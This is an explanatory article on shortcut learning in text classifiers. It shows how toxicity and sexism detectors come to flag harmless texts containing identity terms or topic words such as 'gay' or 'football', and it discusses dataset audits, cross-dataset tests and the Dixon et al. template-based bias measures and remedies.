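# Shortcut learning in text classifiers: when household or demographic words stand in for the label

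## How a text classifier comes to rely on the wrong words

A text classifier is a program that assigns a label to a piece of text. Email providers use classifiers to separate spam from ordinary mail, and online platforms use them to find abusive comments. Developers usually build a classifier by collecting texts, having people label them, and letting an algorithm find whatever features distinguish texts with different labels, rather than writing the rules by hand.

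The label is meant to record a target property, such as whether a comment is abusive, but a classifier can learn to predict the label from something else. Suppose the abusive comments in the training data mention gay people more often than the harmless ones do. The word "gay" then predicts the label, although mentioning gay people is not abuse. If the classifier relies on the word, it will flag some harmless comments just because they contain it. A cue that predicts the label in the training data without being the target property is called a shortcut when the classifier relies on it.

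Two sorts of word matter most for what follows. An identity term names a demographic group, such as "Muslim", "gay" or "women". A topic word, such as "kitchen" or "football", marks what a text is about and says nothing about its attitude. (Usage varies: Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, apply "identity term" to slurs. Neutral names are the harder problem, since they turn up in so much text that nobody would object to.)

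### Training on labelled texts

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier still in common use. As Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in the textbook chapter *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, the program first turns a text into numbers, typically counts of words. It multiplies each count by that word's weight, then adds the results and a constant to get a score z, which can be any number. The formula p = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the score into a probability between 0 and 1. If p is above 0.5, the program gives the text the label.

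Training starts with every weight at zero. For each labelled text, the algorithm computes a loss, a number that grows as the predicted probability moves away from the correct label. In the chapter's example, the classifier gives a film review a 0.70 probability of being positive. The loss is 0.36 if the review is positive and 1.2 if it is negative. The algorithm then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The change in a word's weight is proportional to (y − p)x, where y is the correct label (1 or 0), p is the predicted probability and x is the number of times the word occurs.

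Most of the problem is that the expression includes only the error and the word count, not why the word is in the text.

Newer classifiers usually start from a pretrained language model. Studies of shortcuts most often use BERT, which Google released in 2018. *Masked Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes pretraining as hiding words in ordinary text and having the model predict each one from the words on both sides. Developers then add a small classification layer and fine-tune the model by continuing its training on labelled texts. Because the model represents the whole passage instead of using only word counts, it can in principle distinguish "a nice person" from "not a nice person".

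In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025) point out that standard training minimises the average loss over all training texts, so a cue that works for the majority lowers that average even if it fails badly on a minority. They fine-tuned BERT in the standard way on FDCL18, a collection of tweets labelled for abuse. The fine-tuned model classified 81.3% of the test tweets correctly on average, but only 35.6% in the minority groups, where the usual link between cue and label does not hold.

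### A worked example

In an invented example, a platform has 10,000 comments, of which 1,000 are toxic. The word "gay" occurs in 30 of the toxic comments (3%) and 45 of the 9,000 harmless ones (0.5%). Most comments that contain the word are harmless, but a toxic comment is six times as likely to contain it as a harmless one. This ratio of six is the word's likelihood ratio.

Before looking at any words, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 9, or 10%. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%. (Counting directly gives the same answer: 30 of the 75 comments with the word are toxic.)

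Ordinary training produces this number. Suppose the classifier starts by giving every comment a probability of 0.1. Each of the 30 toxic comments with the word then pushes the word's weight up by 0.9 units, and each of the 45 harmless ones pushes it down by 0.1. The total is 27 units up and 4.5 down, so the weight rises. If p is the probability the classifier gives to comments with the word, the weight stops rising when 30(1 − p) = 45p. This gives p = 0.4, the fraction of comments with the word that are toxic.

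At 40% the comment is still below the threshold. A second word, "kitchen", occurs in 6% of toxic comments and 2% of harmless ones, a likelihood ratio of 3. If the two words occur independently within each class, the ratios multiply, and a comment containing both has odds of 18 to 9, or a 67% probability of being toxic. The classifier therefore flags "My gay brother is painting his kitchen", which contains no hostile word. Logistic regression does the same calculation by adding logarithms. The starting odds contribute −2.20 and the two words contribute 1.79 and 1.10, which gives a score of 0.69 and a probability of 0.67. Real words occur together in more complicated ways, and training partly corrects for that, but weak cues do add up like this.

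In a collection ten times as large, we would expect both words to appear together in 18 toxic comments and 9 harmless ones. Flagging all 27 would classify 18 correctly, while flagging none would classify 9 correctly. If the classifier has no better evidence about these comments, flagging them all is more accurate.

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of texts without the target property that it flags, and its false negative rate is the share of texts with the property that it misses. The larger collection has 90,000 harmless comments, so the 9 wrongly flagged ones add only 0.01 percentage points to the overall false positive rate. Among harmless comments that contain both words, however, the rate is 100%. The overall rate can be very low even when some people cannot mention themselves without being flagged, so researchers compute error rates separately for texts that mention a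 group.

The false negative rate matters for any remedy. If developers make the classifier ignore both words, it may miss up to 18 toxic comments it used to catch.

### The general theory

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) gave the standard account of shortcut learning in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, defining shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more challenging conditions. In their toy example, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: classifying by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by location. The network learned to use location, and its performance dropped to guessing once location was no longer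 informative. Shape is the obvious rule to people, but nothing in the training data marked it as the intended one.

It is less clear why classifiers tend to learn the easier rule. Geirhos and colleagues note that the usual loss function encourages a network to stop learning once it has a simple predictor, and that the usual training algorithm also favours simple functions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey, adds that models favour a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the cue, and that very large models can memorise the exceptions. Both points seem to fit abusive language well. Contempt can be expressed through irony or implication, which makes it harder to detect than the presence of the word "gay".

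Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, call a language task a competency problem if no single feature, such as the presence of one word, should give any information about the label. If there are two labels, both should be equally likely given any one word. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but a competent reader knows that it can follow a negation or be sarcastic, and so judges the whole passage.

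They also show how such correlations get into data. Suppose a collector discards each negative example containing "amazing" with probability r and draws another example in its place. The probability of a positive label given the word is then 1/(2 − r). With r = 0.5, it rises from one half to two thirds. This probability doesn't depend on the number of examples, so collecting more data in the same way gives a more precise estimate of it but doesn't bring it back to one half.

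Gardner and colleagues count every word that predicts a label as a shortcut if the aim is to test understanding of language, but they allow that using "amazing" makes sense if the aim is only to sort reviews. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) argue in *UNMASK* that sentiment words correlate with sentiment labels because they are what the task measures. This second view looks more workable for toxicity, because it separates "idiot", which is often the abuse itself, from "gay", which mostly is not. Developers have to decide which predictive words are shortcuts based on the property they want to detect, because they can't determine this from the data.

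*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) observes that the field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) requires that the cue add information about the label during training but none once the system is in use. By that definition, a group name that is more frequent in abuse both in the training data and on the live platform is not a shortcut. The 2024 survey calls any correlation with a task-irrelevant feature spurious, and calls it a shortcut when a model bases its decisions on it. This wider definition suits false positives better, because a man who mentions his gay brother's kitchen has written a harmless comment whether or not the word "gay" remains correlated with abuse on the live platform.

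### Where the correlations come from

A classifier can come to rely on the wrong words because of how its texts were collected. Garg and colleagues report that harmful content makes up no more than 3% of tweets. At that rate, a team would have to label at least 100,000 random tweets to find 3,000 harmful ones. Teams therefore search for keywords or for topics known to attract abuse, and other words common in the search results become associated with the label. Cooking shows in a dataset of sexist tweets, discussed later, are an example.

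Systematic labelling errors make even a perfectly representative sample misleading. Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) write in *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models* that such errors can come from annotators who are unrepresentative, lack the relevant expertise or hold stereotypes. Toxicity labels are especially prone to these errors because toxicity has no standard definition. If annotators tend to read a dialect as rude, the classifier learns to do the same.

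Some shortcuts reflect real associations in the world. The 2024 survey's running example is a model that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds in photographs. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so even a perfectly representative sample would link water to the label. Similarly, people who abuse a group often name it, so a representative sample of abuse can contain the group's name more often than ordinary conversation does.

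The survey divides correlations into those that exist in the world and those that sampling introduces, and it puts measurement errors in the second class. For text, it helps to treat labelling as a separate source because the remedies differ. Broader collection can dilute a correlation that came from keyword search, but it doesn't fix prejudiced labels, which have to be replaced. When the association is real, more faithful data reproduces it, so developers have to deliberately change the balance of the data or change how the model learns.

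Even without any of these faults, a model can turn a small difference in the data into a larger one in its output, which Shah and colleagues call overamplification. The threshold in the worked example has this effect because it turns a two-in-three chance into a flag every time. Shah and colleagues also note that pretrained word representations carry stereotyped associations, so a fine-tuned classifier may have some before it is trained on any labelled text.

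### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally set aside a random part of their labelled texts, often a fifth, and measure the classifier's accuracy on it. This test shows whether the classifier has merely memorised its training texts, but it cannot detect a shortcut, because a random split puts the same correlation in both parts. In the star and moon case, all three rules would score equally well on held-out pictures.

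*When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes ISOT, a fake-news collection in which every genuine article comes from the news agency Reuters. Simple classifiers built on word frequencies got a perfect score on its held-out articles. Word frequencies are unlikely to reveal so reliably whether a news story is true, but recognising Reuters' house style would be enough to get that score.

Even stop words (function words like "the" and "of") can serve as cues. Liusie, Raina and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Biases to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification Tasks*, removed all other words and found that the class was still predictable well above chance. Models could do well on texts from the same source without stop words, but relying on them could hurt performance on texts from elsewhere.

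Testing on texts from a different source is the obvious remedy, and Geirhos and colleagues want such tests to become standard practice. These tests work best against associations that arose by accident when the texts were collected. If the training labels reflect prejudice, the test labels probably do too, and a false positive counts as a correct answer. If the association is real, it may well hold in the second source too. In that case, a test on harmless texts that contain the cue exposes the problem.

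### Correlation in the data and reliance in the model

Ravuru and Srivastava studied MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They report that the odds of a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present, but stress that such a correlation alone does not show whether a model trained on the data relies on the word.

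To test whether a model relied on a cue, the researchers removed the cue from sentences while preserving the meaning relation, then checked whether the model's prediction changed. After training on the same data, BERT relied on nine of the ten cues that had passed the statistical checks, and RoBERTa, a later model of the same type, relied on six. One cue had an odds ratio of 10, but neither model used it.

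Even weak correlations can matter. Gardner and colleagues studied very common words, such as "for", "to" and "near", that correlate only slightly with one label in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. They gave a trained model single words as inputs. Words with strong statistical evidence of a correlation raised the model's probability for the matching label by 8 to 15 percentage points on average, compared with words that had little such evidence.

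## Cooking shows and football commentary in a dataset of sexist tweets

Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, released about 16,000 tweets that they had labelled as sexist, racist or neither. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, reported that this was by far the most frequently used dataset for detecting abusive language and that a classifier trained on it flagged most tweets about football.

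### Search terms and labels

Waseem and Hovy first searched manually for slurs and other common terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities, then looked for words that recurred in the hateful results. One was #MKR, the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking competition whose viewers often aimed sexist remarks at the female contestants. The final list had 17 search terms, including "MKR", "feminazi", "WomenAgainstFeminism", "gamergate" and "islam terrorism". The first searches also turned up a few very prolific users. Over two months, Waseem and Hovy collected 136,052 tweets and labelled 16,914 of them: 3,383 as sexist, 1,972 as racist and 11,559 as neither.

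They expected these searches to also return harmless uses of the same words, and gave the example of a tweet arguing that banning Muslims from entering a country solves nothing. This is a sensible precaution, because a search term that returns many harmless tweets won't necessarily predict the label. It doesn't help with words that weren't search terms, such as "football".

An outside reviewer, a student of gender studies, then checked the labels. Agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.84 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). However, 85% of the disagreements concerned sexism, and nearly all of the reviewer's changes were to the label "neither". Several involved tweets about the cooking show, including one in which the writer told a contestant called Kat that the others had fought hard too. Waseem and Hovy had labelled it sexist because it singled out one woman, while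 the reviewer saw only a comment on how hard people had worked.

### The cooking show

Klubička and Fernández (2018), in *Examining a hate speech corpus for hate speech detection and popularity prediction*, found the show's hashtag or handle in about 13.6% of the tweets labelled sexist. They objected that more than a tenth of the data on sexism came from one very narrow topic. That is a fair complaint about how well the tweets represent sexism on Twitter, but the hashtag can be a shortcut only if it is more common in sexist tweets than in the others.

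The cooking show's hashtag, #mkr, doesn't seem to mark a tweet as sexist. In a run of about 450 tweets from a public copy of the dataset, the show's hashtag or handle appears in roughly 27% of the tweets labelled sexist and 35% of those labelled "neither". Many of the tweets in the second group just complain about the chicken liver or the scoring. The sample is small, and its 27% is twice Klubička and Fernández's figure, though a search that missed the lower-case spelling "#mkr" could explain most of the gap. Even so, a classifier that learned anything from the hashtag would probably treat it as weak evidence that a tweet is not sexist.

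Kat's name is a better candidate for a shortcut. It appears in about 12% of the sexist tweets in the same sample and 7% of the "neither" tweets. Those percentages are based on only 13 and 20 tweets, but Waseem and Hovy's own classifier, a logistic regression on strings of up to four characters, provides similar evidence. Its fifth most indicative string for sexism was "kat", just behind "sex".

Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) write in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* that most of the sexist tweets relate to debates over an Australian TV show. They give no count, and neither 13.6% nor 27% is close to a majority. Waseem and Hovy themselves write only that "many" of the sexist tweets came from the show's viewers, which they call a sampling effect.

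### Football commentators

To find words that do predict the label, Wiegand and colleagues ranked the vocabulary by pointwise mutual information (PMI). This measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would if they were unrelated:

PMI(w, c) = log₂ [ P(w, c) / (P(w) × P(c)) ] = log₂ [ P(c | w) / P(c) ]

P(c) is the share of all texts that have label c, and P(c | w) is the share among texts containing the word w. A PMI of 0 means the word carries no information about the label, and a negative value means the label is rarer when the word is present. In the invented example of 10,000 comments, 10% of all comments were toxic but 40% of those containing "gay" were, so the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2. The PMI is higher for "Jew" in a real, older abuse dataset by Warner and Hirschberg. Wiegand and colleagues report that almost 80% of the word's 256 mentions occur in abusive posts,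 although only 14.3% of all posts are abusive, which gives a PMI of log₂ (0.80/0.143), or about 2.5.

PMI gives a word that occurs twice, both times in abusive texts, the same score as a word that occurs two hundred times, all in abusive texts. Readers therefore need the word counts to interpret a PMI ranking.

In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, with sexist and racist merged into one abusive class, the ten highest-ranked words were "commentator", "comedian", "football", "announcer", "pedophile", "mankind", "sexist", "sport", "outlaw" and "driver". Few of these are insulting. Wiegand and colleagues traced the football words to tweets about whether women are suited to be football commentators, and noted that these words were frequent and occurred almost exclusively in abusive tweets. The cooking show is missing from the top ten, as one would expect from its PMI of about −0.6 in the sample of 450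 tweets. Wiegand and colleagues made the same list for a Twitter dataset by Founta and others, which is close to a random sample, and found that all ten words were slurs, swear words or insults.

To see whether a classifier relied on such words, Wiegand and colleagues trained FastText, a quick and simple text classifier, on the dataset and ran it on 500 new tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, or about 350. The researchers read the tweets and judged that at most 25 of the 500 (5%) were abusive. The classifier had therefore wrongly flagged at least 68% of the non-abusive tweets.

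The classifier probably flags tweets without the two words less often, though the experiment did not include any for comparison. Davidson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the same dataset and applied it to ordinary tweets. It labelled as sexist 4.8% of those in language typical of white users and 8.3% of those in language typical of black users. The gap between these figures is itself a racial bias, but both are far below 70%.

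A second experiment measured how much the classifier's F1 score depended on such words. F1 combines precision (P), the share of flagged texts that really are abusive, with recall (R), the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags. The formula is F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only if both P and R are high. Wiegand and colleagues calculated F1 separately for the abusive and non-abusive classes and averaged the two, which is called macro F1. The scores here are on a scale from 0 to 100.

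With all words available, the classifier scored 80.5. The researchers then went through the 100 words with the highest PMI and removed 25 that they thought had nothing to do with abuse. The score fell to 74.7. Removing the 17 search terms instead lowered it to 76.3.

The first drop is easier to interpret because "announcer" is not evidence of abuse outside this dataset. The search terms include outright slurs, so part of the second drop is a loss of legitimate evidence. But some search terms were predictive for no good reason. "WomenAgainstFeminism" was associated with abusive tweets and "gamergate" with harmless ones. Wiegand and colleagues also note that their cutoff of 100 words was arbitrary and that there are additional biased words further down the list. They did not report whether the classifier still flagged tweets about football after the 25 words were removed. It could have relied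 on other words common in those tweets.

### Two accounts

More than 70% of the sexist tweets came from two accounts, and 99% of the racist ones came from a third. Klubička and Fernández counted 1,320 and 964 sexist tweets from the first two accounts and 1,927 racist tweets from the third. Wiegand and colleagues call this author bias. Even without seeing account names, a classifier can learn an author's favourite topics and turns of phrase. This raises its score on the usual held-out test, because the same authors appear in the training and test data.

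The problem with this dataset starts with the labels. One of Waseem and Hovy's eleven criteria makes an ambiguous tweet offensive if it is on a relevant topic and its author has an offensive screen name, so the same sentence could get different labels depending on who posted it. The account behind nearly all the racist tweets was named "Vile Islam".

The accounts probably also explain the football words. One of the two large sexist accounts was called "Yes, You're Sexist". Many of the tweets labelled sexist quote somebody who says he is not sexist but can't stand female commentators, comedians or drivers, and some add a sarcastic reply. The account seems to have searched for such remarks to object to them. Klubička and Fernández found that about 30% of the hateful tweets contained "RT", the mark of a quoted tweet, and that some of these were counter-speech labelled as hate. A classifier trained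 on these tweets will tend to flag people who complain about sexism as well as people who make sexist remarks.

Two other research teams added information about who wrote each tweet to the classifier's input and got good results, but they tested only on this dataset. Nearly all the racist tweets in it came from one account, so a program could label everyone else's tweets as not racist and almost always be right.

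The data is also fragile because it depends on so few accounts. Waseem and Hovy published tweet IDs rather than texts, so later researchers had to download the tweets again. In May 2017, Klubička and Fernández could still get 1,942 of the 1,970 racist tweets. *Neural Word Decomposition Models for Abusive Language Detection* (2019) reports retrieving only 17 of them, but 2,914 of the 3,378 sexist tweets. The most likely explanation is that the "Vile Islam" account had disappeared.

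### Scores on other datasets

Wiegand and colleagues first became suspicious of the Waseem and Hovy tweets because the classifier scored higher on them than expected. They had estimated, for each of six datasets, how many of the abusive posts contain an abusive word from a lexicon. Where few do, the abuse is mostly implicit (stereotypes, sarcasm and so on) and should be harder to classify. Five of the six datasets roughly followed this pattern. In the Waseem and Hovy tweets, only 44% of the abusive posts contained such a word, yet the classifier scored 80.5, about nine points more than on the Warner data, where 51% did.

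If the extra points came from peculiarities of one dataset, they should disappear on another. So the researchers trained FastText on each dataset and tested it on the other five.

| Training data | Source | Macro F1 on the same dataset | Macro F1 on the other five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kaggle | Wikipedia | 88.2 | 60.3 to 85.8 |
| Founta | Twitter | 87.3 | 61.3 to 84.7 |
| Razavi | mixed | 83.3 | 60.2 to 73.3 |
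| Warner | mixed | 71.8 | 49.3 to 61.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | Twitter | 80.5 | 53.0 to 61.7 |
| Kumar | Facebook | 70.4 | 55.7 to 69.3 |

The classifier trained on the Waseem and Hovy tweets lost at least 19 points on every other dataset it was tested on. Random guessing on two balanced classes would score about 50. By contrast, the Kaggle and Founta classifiers did nearly as well on each other's data as on their own, even though one set comes from Wikipedia and the other from Twitter. Both datasets started as random samples, to which their makers added abusive posts.

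Not all of the loss is due to shortcuts, because the datasets also define abuse differently. *On Cross-Dataset Generalization in Automatic Detection of Online Abuse* (2020) points out that the "neither" class in the Waseem and Hovy data mixes harmless tweets with abuse that is not sexist or racist, and so leaves that class out of its test set. A classifier trained on general abuse would flag a vicious but non-sexist insult to a contestant, which would count as an error because the tweet is labelled "neither". A classifier trained only on sexism and racism has not been taught to recognise ordinary swearing at strangers. The football test avoids this problem because the researchers read the tweets themselves, so it is better evidence for false positives, although it covers only two words.

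### Possible remedies

Wiegand and colleagues suggest adding randomly chosen tweets that contain the biased words. Random tweets about football are rarely sexist, so adding them weakens the link between the word and the label. This doesn't take many tweets. If 100 abusive tweets contain "football" and no harmless ones do, adding about 185 harmless tweets with the word would lower the abusive share of tweets containing it to 35%, the average for the dataset, and bring the PMI to zero. But somebody has to know which words to fix. Wiegand and colleagues think the method works when there are only a few, and admit that treating "announcer", "commentator", "football" and "sport" would still leave other biased words in this dataset.

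Their remedy for author bias is to limit the number of tweets per author. A limit of 50 would shrink the racist class from 1,942 tweets to 65 and the sexist class from 3,126 to about 940, by Klubička and Fernández's counts. The drop shows how little independent evidence of racism the dataset contained, which isn't really an argument against the limit. The only real solution is to collect tweets from more people.

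Testing on another dataset reveals problems that nobody had thought to look for, though it doesn't fix them. It requires a second dataset with a similar definition of abuse, which may not exist for a narrow category such as sexism. In that case, Wiegand and colleagues recommend at least printing the words with the highest PMI. This takes little effort, and here it would have exposed the football problem before anyone trained a classifier.

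These remedies assume that the way the texts were sampled is the main problem. But the six datasets came from different websites, so differences between them could be due to either the sampling or the source. Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, tried to separate the two. They drew samples of 20,000 posts from each of two large collections, one of Wikipedia discussions and one of comments from the platform Civil Comments. Some samples were random, and others contained only posts with words such as "immigration", "muslim" or "feminism", which tend to attract abuse.

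| Source | F1 for abusive posts, random samples | F1 for abusive posts, topic samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia discussions | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Topic sampling made abuse harder to detect in both collections, but Razo and Kübler conclude that the source has more influence than the sampling. They put the effect of sampling at about 1%, which seems too low. Averaging their F1 scores over both classes, as Wiegand and colleagues did, gives a difference of 6.6 points for Wikipedia and 2.7 for Civil Comments. On the same measure, random samples from the two sources differ by about 16 points, so Razo and Kübler's main conclusion holds.

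Razo and Kübler's replication has less bearing on false positives than it may seem to. They measured how hard each sample was for a classifier trained on the same sample, and did not check whether their classifiers flagged harmless posts about immigration. Their topic samples also kept harmless posts in the same proportion as the collection, with no prolific accounts added. The Waseem and Hovy data lacked the harmless football tweets, which raised the score rather than lowering it. The replication is a good reason not to blame every low score on keyword search, but it does not refute the football result.

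### Later datasets

Researchers kept using the Waseem and Hovy tweets after these criticisms. *Reducing Gender Bias in Abusive Language Detection* (2018) had already used them to study bias, testing gender swapping on the sexist subset. Most researchers who built new sexism datasets still had to search for their material.

Sharifirad and Matwin (2019), in *When a Tweet is Actually Sexist*, found that the tweets collected around #mkr were biased and did not cover the different types of sexism. They built their own dataset of about 3,000 tweets by searching for 290 hashtags, including #mkr. Using more hashtags makes it less likely that a single programme dominates, though all the tweets still come from conversations where people use hashtags about women or harassment.

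A team at GESIS, a German social science institute, took its categories of sexism from the questionnaires that psychologists use to measure it. Some of its 10,000 tweets came from earlier datasets, and others were newly collected and begin with "call me sexist, but". Searching for this phrase is a clever way to find sexism on any subject, since people attach it to opinions about football, driving and much else. But "Yes, You're Sexist" also seems to have collected tweets of this sort. If the harmless tweets in the training data don't begin the same way, a classifier can use the phrase itself as a shortcut.

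*Dataset Creation and Baseline Models for Sexism Detection in Hausa* (2025) describes a different approach, in which 66 survey participants contributed sexist expressions in Hausa, a West African language. Asking people avoids the need for search terms and brings in culturally specific expressions that an outsider would not know to search for, but the range of topics depends on what the participants thought of. If the non-sexist examples come from somewhere else, a classifier could learn to tell survey answers from other writing.

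*Hidden behind the obvious* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2022) reviewed studies in which classifiers still usually did poorly on datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Macro F1 most commonly fell by 20 to 40 points, though fine-tuned language models such as BERT held up somewhat better than older methods. Those studies are several years old, but Korakakis et al. (2025) measured a weakness in BERT on minority groups, which suggests that a better model does not remove the problem by itself. They used FDCL18, another name for the Founta dataset, which was one of the two that looked best in the comparison above. Since they trained and tested on the same dataset, their result doesn't show how far the score would fall on a different one.

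## Identity terms in Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity

Keyword search explains much of the problem with the Waseem and Hovy tweets, but a classifier can learn the same kind of shortcut from comments that nobody chose by keyword. In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) found that classifiers trained on discussions between Wikipedia editors gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". They worked at Jigsaw, a Google unit that develops tools against online abuse. Later researchers adopted much of their test and remedy.

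### The comments and their labels

Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, extracted 63 million comments from Wikipedia's public talk pages, where editors discuss articles, written between 2004 and 2015. Only 0.9% of a random sample of 37,611 were personal attacks, so the researchers added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for such attacks, taking five from around each block. In this second sample, 16.9% were attacks. At least ten crowdworkers labelled each comment in the two samples. Their agreement was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.45, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

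Dixon's team used a set of labels published as *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, for which crowdworkers judged whether comments were toxic. A toxic comment is one so rude, disrespectful or unreasonable that it is likely to make people leave the discussion. The team had 127,820 comments for training and 31,866 for testing, of which 9.6% were toxic.

If the sampling was the same as for the attack labels, nobody selected comments for the word "gay". Its association with toxicity then probably reflects how people on Wikipedia used it, often as an insult. Dixon and colleagues published the frequencies of 13 identity terms, including these:

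| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% |

The figures for "gay" resemble those in the invented example of 10,000 comments, but the real imbalance is worse because the 0.5% is the word's share of all comments, not just harmless ones as in the example. About 58% of comments containing "gay" are toxic (3% × 9.6% / 0.5%). Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Demographics Should Not Be the Reason of Toxicity*, counted directly and found that 57.4% of 868 comments containing the word were toxic. For "black" they found 13.1%, not far above the average for all comments.

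Google's *Pinpointing the Bias*, an account written for developers, makes the stronger claim that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender were labelled toxic. In the published data, this is true of "gay" but not of "black" or "Mexican" (21.6% toxic). Google may have audited different data.

### From imbalance to a high score

Here the word "gay" alone puts a comment at 58%, while the invented example needed two words to pass 50%. Other words can outweigh this evidence in a long comment, but the other words in "I am a gay man" provide almost no evidence. The sentence is also short, and toxic comments tend to be shorter than harmless ones.

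The classifier was a convolutional neural network, which looks at short runs of neighbouring words, so it could in principle have learned to treat "I am a gay man" differently from an insult. Dixon and colleagues think it had too few harmless examples to learn from, so training rarely penalised it for treating "gay" itself as a sign of toxicity. By Zhang's counts, only about 370 of nearly 160,000 comments were harmless and contained the word.

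Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018) report in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* that a baseline toxicity classifier gave "Some people are gay" a 98% probability of being toxic and "Some people are straight" 2%. The word "gay" alone would justify a probability of only 58%.

### The template test

The ordinary test set is little help here because probably only about 170 of its 31,866 comments contain "gay", and more than half of those are toxic. Dixon and colleagues therefore wrote an artificial test.

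"Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification" (Dixon et al., 2018) describes a set of 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic, built from a hand-made list of 51 common identity terms, such as "gay", "Muslim", "Canadian" and "elderly". The sentences came from templates with a gap for the term and a label decided in advance. "I am a ___ person, ask me anything" and "___ people are just like everyone else" are harmless whichever term fills the gap, while "___ people are gross and universally terrible" is always toxic.

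Each model scored every sentence. To count errors, the researchers used the score threshold at which that model's false positive and false negative rates were equal on the ordinary test set. They then computed both rates for each term. The sentences for "gay" and "Canadian" are identical except for the term, so any difference in their error rates must come from the term.

### The measures

The false positive equality difference (FPED) summarises how uneven the classifier is across terms:

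FPED = Σ |FPR − FPR_t|

FPR is the false positive rate on all the template sentences, FPR_t is the rate on those that contain term t, and the sum runs over all terms. The false negative equality difference (FNED) is the same sum with false negative rates in place of false positive rates.

Suppose a test has four terms and 100 harmless sentences for each. The classifier flags 50 of the sentences with "gay", 30 with "Muslim", 10 with "Canadian" and 10 with "elderly" as toxic. The overall false positive rate is 100/400, or 0.25. The rates for the four terms differ from it by 0.25, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.15, which add up to an FPED of 0.60.

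A longer list of terms tends to give a larger sum, so the average gap (0.15 here) is easier to interpret. The measure also doesn't reflect how high the error rates are. Zhang and colleagues point out that a useless classifier that gives every sentence the same label has an FPED and an FNED of zero.

A third measure, based on AUC, doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Computing it separately for each term can hide the problem. If harmless texts containing "gay" score 0.6 and toxic ones 0.9, while harmless texts without the word score 0.1 and toxic ones 0.5, the AUC is 1 within each group. Yet the harmless texts containing "gay" still score higher than the toxic texts without it.

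Pinned AUC detects this because it is calculated on a mix of equal numbers of texts with the term and texts drawn from the whole test set. If, for simplicity, none of the texts in the second half contain "gay" and half the texts in each group are toxic, the classifier ranks one in four toxic–harmless pairs wrongly, so the pinned AUC is 0.75. The pinned AUC equality difference is the sum of the gaps between each term's pinned AUC and the AUC on all the template sentences.

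### Adding harmless texts

To correct the imbalance, Dixon and colleagues added harmless texts containing the over-represented terms until each term's toxic share matched that of the whole dataset. The problem had arisen because harmless comments about gay people were scarce on talk pages, so the researchers took passages from Wikipedia articles. They assumed that these passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 confirmed that 99.5% were.

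They balanced toxic and non-toxic texts separately within each range of text lengths. If the added non-toxic passages had all been long, short texts containing "gay" would still have been mostly toxic, and the classifier might have learned to label such texts toxic.

The team added 4,620 texts, less than 4% of the training data. By Zhang's counts, "gay" alone would need about 3,500 texts if one ignored length. As a control, the team trained another model with 4,620 randomly chosen article texts. They trained each model ten times.

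| Measure | Original | Balanced texts added | Random texts added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUC, ordinary comments | 0.960 | 0.959 | 0.957 |
| AUC, template sentences | 0.952 | 0.960 | 0.946 |
| FPED | 74.13 | 52.94 | 77.72 |
| FNED | 36.73 | 30.73 | 36.91 |
| Equality difference for pinned AUC | 6.37 | 4.07 | 6.84 |

The FPED figures presumably sum the gaps over all ten training runs, because no gap can exceed 1 and 51 terms could not add up to 74 in a single run. On that reading, the average gap between a term's false positive rate and the overall rate fell from about 15 percentage points to 10, a 29% reduction that left most of the unevenness in place. The control shows that the reduction came from the choice of texts, since random texts slightly widened the gaps.

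AUC on ordinary comments fell by only 0.001, but this is weak evidence about toxic comments that mention gay people, because the ordinary test set has so few of them. The fall in FNED is somewhat more reassuring, although FNED too measures unevenness rather than how much toxicity the classifier misses.

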